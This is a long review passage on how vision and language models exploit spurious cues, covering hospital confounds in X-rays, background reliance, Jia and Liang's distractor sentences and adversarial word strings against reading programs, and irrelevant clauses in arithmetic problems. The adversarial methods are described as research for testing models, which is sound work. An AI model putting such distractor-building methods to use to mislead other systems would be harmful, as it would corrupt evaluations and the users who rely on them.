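A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank two X-rays from the same one. In Indiana it scored 0.815. The network therefore did no worse in Indiana than at either of its own hospitals, and the combined score of 0.931 was too high. The Indiana score is imprecise because it rests on only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks did significantly worse at an outside hospital in only three of the study's five comparisons.

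To check that the imbalance was responsible, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new data from them and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new data from the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The researchers had changed little except the rates, so the network must have used the hospital as a cue when that helped it predict pneumonia. A standard test, using new data from the same two hospitals, would have favoured the network that did worse in Indiana.

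Popular versions of this study give the credit to a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The evidence for the marker comes from another network, which the researchers trained to name the hospital and which did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It responded strongly to the marker but didn't need it. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. Nor had the pneumonia network stopped using the lungs altogether, or it would have done little better than chance within a single hospital. (It might have had some help from differences between departments, which had different scanners and somewhat different rates of pneumonia.)

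### The tag on the horse pictures

Researchers often call this kind of failure a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in a classifier of horse photographs.

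Researchers compared two programs on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The programs scored almost the same on horses, 80.45% and 81.60% on a measure called average precision. The researchers traced each program's score backwards through the calculation to find out what it had used, dividing the score among the inputs at every step until each pixel had a share. For the first program, the largest shares fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags when the collection became a benchmark.

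The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the program no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the program classified the picture as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map of pixel shares because they changed only the suspected cue.

However, the program that read the tag used an older method called Fisher vectors, which gathers statistics about small edge patterns in eight areas of the picture and gives them to a linear classifier. The other program, a deep network, hardly changed its answer when the tag disappeared. It also recognised boats by their outlines, while the older program relied on the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues think that the deep network benefited from earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied and includes zebras and a type of horse. A critic can cite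 the tag to show that a program may score well by using a bad rule, but not as evidence of a fault particular to deep learning.

The deep network had a different weakness. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through the maps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups.

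Lapuschkin and colleagues mention another example of such learning, the famous classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made that classifier bad on purpose to test whether people would spot the problem. They chose 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on features from an early stage of a network. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of the pictures had determined the answers, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the flaw was built in, the experiment is evidence about explanations and doesn't show how often classifiers rely on snow.

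### A pasted elephant and exchanged backgrounds

Mitchell's essay cites an experiment that Marcus also praised. In *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), the researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. They then ran an object detector trained on ordinary scenes, including photographs of elephants. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled the elephant a chair in one. It also stopped detecting some objects that the elephant didn't touch, or changed their labels.

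To see how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. By a fairly lenient standard, the detector's findings about the original objects changed in 20.6% of the positions. The figure was 4.5% when they left out positions where the pasted object covered any part of an original object.

Pasting an elephant into a photograph of a living room puts it in an unusual context, but it also creates sharp artificial edges and often hides part of something else. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The researchers saw similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so an unlikely combination of objects can't be the whole explanation. They suspected that the main cause was interference, meaning that a detector's description of one object includes pixels from its surroundings. In one picture, a detector labelled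 a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle around the cat didn't help, but when they also blacked out the pixels inside the rectangle that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat".

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used a better control. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They then cut out each object and pasted it onto two backgrounds, one from another picture in the same group and one from a picture in a random group. Both composites contain artificial edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the wrong kind of background.

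For a standard ResNet-50, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with a new background of the right kind and 76.3% with a random one. Pasting the object onto a new background of the right kind lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and making the background random lowered it by another 6. Researchers who compared only the original photographs with the random-background ones could easily have attributed all 20 points to the misleading background. The drop from a background of the right kind to a random one was between 6 and 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and between 13 and 22 for networks trained on the nine groups alone.

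Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, still classified about 40% to 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The size of the removed area may have helped, since it hints at the size of the object. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the original photographs needed the background for about 35% of them. Artificial edges may have raised this estimate, because it counts a picture as needing its background if the network failed on the pasted version.

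They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network name the background's group. This worst-case figure doesn't measure how often such backgrounds occur. More encouragingly, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy lost less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Using context isn't wrong in itself, and people do it too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden.

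### Birds that the network could recognise after all

All these experiments show what determined a network's answer, but not what else the network had learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network could have learned a great deal more. Their main test was telling waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of pictures that researchers made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures.

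Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on this set, and on versions where the background matched in 50% or 100% of the pictures. They tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
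|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The last network was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most of the pictures in its worst group. Yet with no further training, it could classify the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The researchers found that its score for a picture was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", a duck contributes +2, and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". If a grey background contributes 0, the same duck's total is +2, and the network correctly answers "waterbird".

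If the network already calculates features of the bird, changing the weights on its features should be enough to repair it. The last layer of a classifier takes the features calculated by earlier layers and gives each one a weight for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as good as the best methods that retrain the whole network. Average accuracy, weighted to match the original training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect when a network stops using a cue that usually works. The same method made a much smaller repair to a standard ImageNet network, raising its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%.

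This is the main difficulty for anyone who infers from a cow on a beach that a network has no concept of a cow. The network may have features that reliably pick out cows, but give too much weight to grass when it classifies a picture. In the terms used earlier, the error is then a fault of performance, and the competence can be recovered. The test on grey backgrounds involved no new training, which weakens the objection that the new last layer learned the concept from balanced pictures that people had to select. A stronger objection is that the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it may not have learned much about them from Waterbirds.

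Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on simpler pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always predicted the label, the network relied on it completely and got 0% right when the halves disagreed. Even so, a simple classifier could recover the type of clothing from the network's internal features. The classifier did much worse when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. So an easy cue does sometimes prevent a network from learning a harder one.

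Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining as a repair on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.29% to 77.72%. Some internal features the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so reweighting them could not separate the two.

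The patch may not have caused the original errors, though. Before the repair, the network's accuracy on cancers with a patch pasted in was 65.00%, about as low as on cancers without one. After the repair, it rose to 98.61%, well above the accuracy on cancers without a patch. Every patch on a cancer was artificial, so the new layer might have learned to recognise pasted patches, replacing one spurious cue with another.

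### Spurious cues in newer models

Vision-language models learn from far more varied pictures than ImageNet classifiers, which has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with text, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than simple linear classifiers, and larger versions more robust than smaller ones.

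Tests with unaltered photographs give similar results. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual settings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the unusual ones. As with the camera traps, it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't account for all of it.

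*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 larger models that answer questions about pictures. It started with questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and kept those where further checks indicated that a spurious cue had caused the error. This left 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 types of cue. The best model answered only 37.1% correctly. Because the questions came from one model's failures, this figure doesn't measure how common such errors are, but other models shared many of them. As with Waterbirds, a modest amount of suitable training data greatly improved accuracy. Additional training on artificial examples of the cues raised it to 78.4%, including on types of cue that the training had not covered.

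*CueClash* (November 2026) suggests that the strongest models still use convenient cues in the layout of a picture. It asked models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, about objects in three-dimensional scenes, such as whether one would fit into a gap. An object's width in the picture is usually a good guide to its real width, but not when the object is much nearer the camera than the gap. The leading models answered 76% to 86% of the questions correctly, and their answers tended to follow the flat picture. This tendency measured 18 to 37 points with pictures, but only 4 to 6 when the models received a map and coordinates instead. The models ran at low reasoning effort and might do better with more. The test concerns apparent size rather than background, so it doesn't show whether the models would fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

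*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that turn tissue images into features for other programs to use, and found that all ten still strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When programs using these features misclassified a cancer, the researchers could often trace the error to images of other cancers from the same centre. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real chest X-rays to add or change signs of disease, and reports that current diagnostic models may rely on related findings instead of the one they are supposed to detect.

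*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's diagnoses don't necessarily depend on the hospital just because the model encodes it. It describes an experiment in which Zhang removed most of the information about the hospital from the features of a pathology model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. In that task at least, the model had learned to recognise both the disease and the hospital.

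## The distractor sentence: reading tests passed without reading

Programs that work with text can also reach the right answer by relying on cues that merely accompany it, such as words that the question and passage share. The best-known demonstration, which both Marcus and Mitchell cited, comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of a passage that looked as if it answered the question but didn't. Programs that scored well on the standard test often took their answer from that sentence.

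The standard test was SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a string of words in the paragraph, so a program only has to choose where it begins and ends. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when the program's answer shares some words with the right answer. The best program in 2017 scored 84.7%, and people scored 91.2%.

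One paragraph describes Peyton Manning as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a program called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and the program answered "Jeff Dean".

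### How to build a distractor

Jia and Liang wrote a program that makes distractor sentences from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaces some important words with opposites or closely related words, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and turns the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers corrected the grammar, and others threw out any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the right answer. This left up to five distractors per question. Jia and Liang tried all of them on the model being tested and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

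Across sixteen published programs, the mean score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This is a worst-case figure because of the last step. In another version, Jia and Liang added one approved sentence, chosen at random without testing it on any program, and the mean score was about 47%. People's score on this version fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. The programs therefore lost about 29 points and people about 3, which is a fairer comparison than one based on the 36.4% figure.

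### Opposite faults with one name

The paper's title uses the same word, "adversarial", as the work on altered photographs, but Jia and Liang point out that the two kinds of attack exploit opposite weaknesses. The altered school bus still looks like a school bus, but the network changes its answer, which they call oversensitivity. In the reading test, the program fails to notice a change that matters, which they call overstability. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ in only two words but report different events, and a program that uses either sentence to answer a question about Tesla has missed the difference.

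The two failures look alike at the level of the whole paragraph, so the contrast between them is easy to overlook. In both, someone adds something that should leave the answer unchanged, and the answer changes. They differ in why the addition works. For the four programs that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the distractor, so the programs had mistaken it for the sentence they needed.

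The same paper also contains an attack closer to the one on photographs. Jia and Liang searched for ten-word strings, ignoring grammar and sense, that would make a particular program fail. These reduced the mean score of the four programs from 75.7% to 6.7%. Even strings made only of common English words, chosen without using the question, reduced it to 46.1%, a drop that words shared with the question don't readily explain. Much of the damage was specific to the program attacked. Strings designed against one version of BiDAF cut its score to 4.8% but left two versions of a different program at about 60%. The grammatical distractors carried over to other programs much better.

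The grammatical distractors are also better evidence about comprehension than invisible changes to photographs. Understanding the question about Elway means, at least in part, knowing that wearing the number 37 doesn't make a man 38 years old, and that Champ Bowl XXXIV is not Super Bowl XXXIII. A program that treats the two sentences as interchangeable has failed at what the test was supposed to measure. An invisible change to a photograph of a bus doesn't test such a distinction, because a person can ignore the change without knowing anything about buses.

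### When shared words replace inference

The Jeff Dean error suggests a rule, namely to look for the sentence that has the most in common with the question. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a similar rule more directly. They used a task called natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example:

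- "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge".
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

A program could get the first pair right by understanding it or by following the rule "answer yes if every word of the second sentence occurs in the first", which gives the wrong answer for the second pair. Training on MNLI, the usual dataset for this task, would do little to correct a program that used the rule. Among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule is right for about 89% of the pairs it applies to.

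They then wrote 30,000 new pairs from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four programs, including BERT, a Google language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text before its training on MNLI. BERT got 84% on MNLI's own test. On the new pairs, all four programs were almost always right when the rule was right, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases when it was wrong.

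Random guessing would have scored 50%, so a score close to zero shows that something consistently led the program to the wrong answer. BERT got none of the pairs right in which the second sentence only swapped the people round, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People found the sentences harder than MNLI's, but paid workers did about equally well where the rule worked (75% right) and where it failed (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

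### The word "not"

Another 2019 study, Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test where the suspicious cue was in the answer options. The test gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two further statements connects them. One question has the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The options are that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and that all of them do. The first is correct, because people can avoid Google only if the alternatives don't lead back to it.

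BERT's best run out of twenty scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. This seemed too good, since the question about Google requires some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, and BERT had only 1,210 arguments to train on. Niven and Kao found that the correct option contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one. When only one option contained "not", choosing it gave the right answer 61% of the time. They then removed the claims and reasons, which left no argument to understand, and trained BERT on the options alone. Its best score was still 71%.

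They then balanced the cues by adding a second version of every question with the opposite claim. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the reason stays the same, the correct option becomes the one in which all other search engines redirect to Google. Any rule that ignores the claim picks the same option in both versions and is right once, so it scores 50%. BERT's best score on the balanced test was 53%, and its mean was 50%.

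The word "not" alone can't explain the original 77%. In the test questions, it pointed to the right option only 52% of the time. BERT must have used other cues, and Niven and Kao found several, including common words such as "is" and "do". They noticed that BERT depended less on the strongest cue than simpler programs did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what it learned from those 1,210 arguments, but it goes too far if it means that BERT could not have learned more from better ones.

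### From an odd error to a rule

These programs could not explain their answers, so researchers had to infer the rule from the errors. A single error fits many rules. BiDAF might have answered "Jeff Dean" because the sentence resembled the question, because it came last, or because of some peculiarity of the name. A control can separate these possibilities if the suspected cue no longer points to the right answer and the task remains intact. The balanced arguments were built to meet the first condition. Testing people, as McCoy and colleagues did, helps check the second, because a program's low score means little if the question no longer has a clear answer.

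Jia and Liang found some evidence for the shared-word explanation. Programs resisted the distractor more often when the question and the original paragraph had a phrase in common. For one version of BiDAF, the question and paragraph shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where it resisted the distractor and 21.0% of those where it did not. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves the distractor with little in common with the question.

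Jia and Liang also found that training BiDAF on paragraphs with distractors only seemed to fix the problem. Its score on the attacked test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they used different fake answers and put the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph, it scored only 39.2%, against 34.3% for the version without the extra training. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean.

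McCoy and colleagues had more success when they added 30,000 pairs like those in their test, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to the training data. Most of the programs then did very well. To check whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they left some types of sentence out of the training. BERT handled some of the missing types correctly but failed completely on others. One failure was that, after seeing many passive sentences that did not imply their partner, it rejected the passive sentences that did.

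The controls identify the rule a program used, but the program may still contain the information needed for a better one. McCoy and colleagues cite other research in which BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. They think BERT probably had this information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. Similarly, the waterbird network could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. But one of the other three programs receives no information about word order, so no training could teach it who paid whom in these sentences.

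### Later models on reading and inference

The original results hold up for models of that generation. *UNMASK* (August 2026) retrained BERT on MNLI in the usual way and reports accuracy of 1% to 10% on the three types of pair for which McCoy and colleagues' rules fail. The best repair it tested raised these figures to between 19% and 55%. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024), adding one random distractor lowered the F1 score of a small reading program based on ELECTRA, a later relative of BERT, from 86% to 71%, about half the loss of the 2017 programs.

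Large language models, by contrast, can attempt these tasks without special training. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, gave McCoy and colleagues' sentences and four other inference tests to six models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models did poorly on the sentences with no worked examples in the prompt, and much better with even one. The examples came from the tests themselves, so they may have shown the models that shared words were a bad guide to the answer. On MNLI, at least, the models' errors also looked less like the product of a crude rule. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest model's errors, and in every one the right answer was open to some interpretation.

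*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that longer distractors still lowered models' scores. It tested questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. Adding four misleading paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reported in November 2026 that when nouns were removed from MNLI sentences, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The test resembles Niven and Kao's test with the options alone, and the results might mean that the models use cues in the remaining words or remember the sentences. But some of the task can still be done without nouns, since "I don't care" clearly conflicts with "I care". On a harder inference test, the three models kept only 23% to 26%.

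### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

Researchers have since moved the distractor from reading tests to school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to problems, such as one giving the age of a character's father. Two older OpenAI models consistently solved at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve. This measure is strict, since failing any one of a problem's many versions counts as failing the problem. As in the reading tests, results depended on how much wording the added sentence shared with the problem, but the size of the number in it hardly mattered. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information helped.

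The version that drew the most attention appeared in *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy over the whole set of such problems fell as follows.

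| Model (2024) | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations "without truly understanding their meaning" and match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They also reported lower scores after changing only the names and numbers in a problem. That second finding looks weaker now, because *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a statistically significant effect in only 40% of the models it tested.

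The finding about irrelevant clauses depends on whether the clauses really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 replication that tested two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its problems, so the replication used 945 clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in the same style. Across the full set, accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The post argues that the models had been making a reasonable guess, since people seldom mention in a question that some fruit is small unless the size matters.

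This is a serious objection, but the sorting has its own problem. If GPT-5.5 is misled by the same clauses as the models under test, it will label them ambiguous and remove the problems that cause errors. One rejected clause gave last month's sale price, which many people would ignore when working out what something costs now. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, though the drop was negligible on its selection too. People's answers to the same problems would help settle this, as they did for the reading test. They might not be perfect, because Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and some adults do worse.

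Other recent tests still find that distractors do harm, though the amount varies widely between models. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial problems so that they could control exactly what was irrelevant. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set, which Jia and Liang's retraining had not achieved. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors lowered the scores of models designed for step-by-step reasoning by 14 to 20 points on problems in Bengali. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Most of the models, all with downloadable weights, coped with 32 such rules. At least three were still perfect with 128, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell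 to 65% with 64.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) used a closer control. For each distracting clause, they wrote a neutral one of the same length that contained the same number. In 346 cases, Llama 3.3 70B solved the problem with the neutral clause but failed with the distracting one. Since the length and the number were the same, the cause must be what the distracting clause appears to mean, although this doesn't show whether the model's reading of it was reasonable.

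Qu and Gomes then looked for where in the model's 80 successive layers the calculation went wrong. One layer at a time, they copied the model's internal representation of the neutral version into the failing version and measured how far this restored the right answer. Copying worked almost perfectly up to layer 22 and hardly at all by layer 36. Other experiments suggested that the model selects its operations, such as subtraction, between those two layers, before it fills in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 components in that range corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere.

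Qu and Gomes therefore argue that the model strips away the story and represents the structure of the problem, but then picks a wrong operation because of the clause. They reject the idea that its reasoning breaks down altogether. The 134 components involved also help the model solve problems without a distractor. When the researchers switched them off, the model solved only 47% of the distractor-free problems it had previously got right.

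## The school bus on its side: ordinary objects in unfamiliar views

Marcus and Davis show a picture of a school bus on its side that a network mislabelled as a snowplow. Unlike a passage with a distractor sentence, the picture contains nothing added to mislead. The bus has its usual shape and paint, and only its position is unusual, so the error suggests that the network can recognise a bus from some angles but not others.

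### Thirty objects in random poses

The picture comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). The researchers bought about 100 detailed 3D models of objects and kept the best 30, mostly vehicles. They made pictures of them with a renderer, a program that can show a 3D model from any angle, and used a plain background so that scenery could not affect the results. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, named 83.2% of the pictures correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances. It gets 77.45% on ImageNet's own photographs, so the 3D models were realistic enough for it to recognise.

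Six numbers specify an object's pose, three for position and three for rotation. Alcorn and colleagues drew these numbers at random, three million times per object. For the median object, the network gave the right label for 3.09% of the poses. It recognised the school bus in 3.48% of its poses, the jeep in 0.29% and the umbrella in 49.88%.

This is the basis of the paper's headline figure, that networks misclassify 97% of poses. The researchers call the failures "adversarial poses", but they sampled the poses without regard to the network's answers, so the figure is an average, not a worst case. The views were unusual, though, because every angle was equally likely and a jeep was upside down about as often as it was upright. Many objects were also far from the camera, and the network did best on close ones. The 97% is therefore not the error rate to expect on images from a camera on a road.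 The paper gives no score for people on the same poses.

The researchers did use a search when they wanted a particular wrong label. Their program changed each pose number slightly, measured how the loss for that label changed, and adjusted the pose to make the label more likely. In the median case it reached the chosen label in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for trying poses at random. The overturned bus is therefore a mixed case, because buses do sometimes lie on their sides, which makes the views more natural than an invisible pattern of pixel changes, but a search can still pick out the worst of them.

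Small rotations also caused errors. The researchers started from poses that the network recognised and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused a wrong label was typically between 8 and 10 degrees.

AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently mislabelled, but this is little evidence that errors carry over between networks, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses. The detector YOLOv3 is a better test, because it recognised 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 got right. It failed on 75.5% of those that Inception-v3 got wrong.

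To check whether computer graphics caused the failures, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 real photographs of such objects that the network had misclassified, and posed their 3D models to match. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs showing unusual views. The researchers then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found confident errors in the footage. These checks show that the failures happen with real objects, but not how often, because the researchers had looked for failures in both cases.

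### New photographs from the same source

Critics could ask for a test with no computer graphics or strange angles. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built one by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They took Flickr pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and had at least ten paid online workers judge whether each one showed a given category. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

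Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. One of the best went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. A program based on Fisher vectors, the older method behind the classifier that relied on copyright tags in horse pictures, fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, so the drop was not peculiar to deep learning. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted their new scores well:

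new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 68.6% on the new one. Each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new test, so better models lost slightly less. If years of competition had merely tuned the models to the old test pictures, we would expect better models to lose more.

Recht and colleagues traced the drop to how the photographs were selected. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. The main version of ImageNetV2 roughly matched the original on this measure. On a second version, made up of the photographs workers picked most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Both versions came from the same source and had correct labels, but the models' scores on them differed by about 14 points.

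Part of the drop may also come from how the photographs were matched, because with only ten or so judgements per picture, some will look more obvious than they are. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis by Logan Engstrom and others, which put the real drop below 3.6 points. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets, so the new photographs weren't harder for everyone. Even the larger drop is weak evidence of missing understanding, because a model that correctly names 72% of new photographs, out of 1,000 possible categories, is applying those categories to new cases, although less reliably than its original score suggested.

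### Random viewpoints and damaged pictures

The *ObjectNet* test set (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the problem of the overturned bus. It contains about 50,000 photographs of everyday objects in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Paid workers took the pictures with a phone app, and the researchers randomized the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint so that a network can't rely on the usual setting or angle. Nobody used a network to choose the pictures, so the set avoids the main objection to a search.

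*ObjectNet* reports that image classifiers performed 40% to 45% worse on its photographs than on other tests. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis by Borji, objected that the photographs often show a cluttered scene, while the classifiers are designed to label one main object. If a photograph of a teapot also contains a chair, the answer "chair" is marked wrong, but it doesn't show that the classifier can't recognise a teapot. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), performance improved by 20% to 30% when the classifiers saw only the part of the picture containing the object, but a substantial drop remained. It is still hard to say how much of that drop is due to viewpoint, because the backgrounds and rotations changed together.

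ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of damaged photographs, keeps the viewpoint and changes the quality of the picture. According to *RobustART* (2021), it applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each kind comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The benchmark is useful because the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. But painting artificial snow over a sunny photograph doesn't reproduce everything else that differs on a snowy day, such as the light, the clutter and what people are doing.

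### A test made from one network's mistakes

The lowest scores in this dispute come from ImageNet-A, a set of "natural adversarial examples" that Hendrycks and colleagues built by discarding every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Two versions of the network each classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers removed the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. A second filter limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cats labelled as lynxes, to 15 examples, and people then chose 7,500 clear pictures from the remainder.

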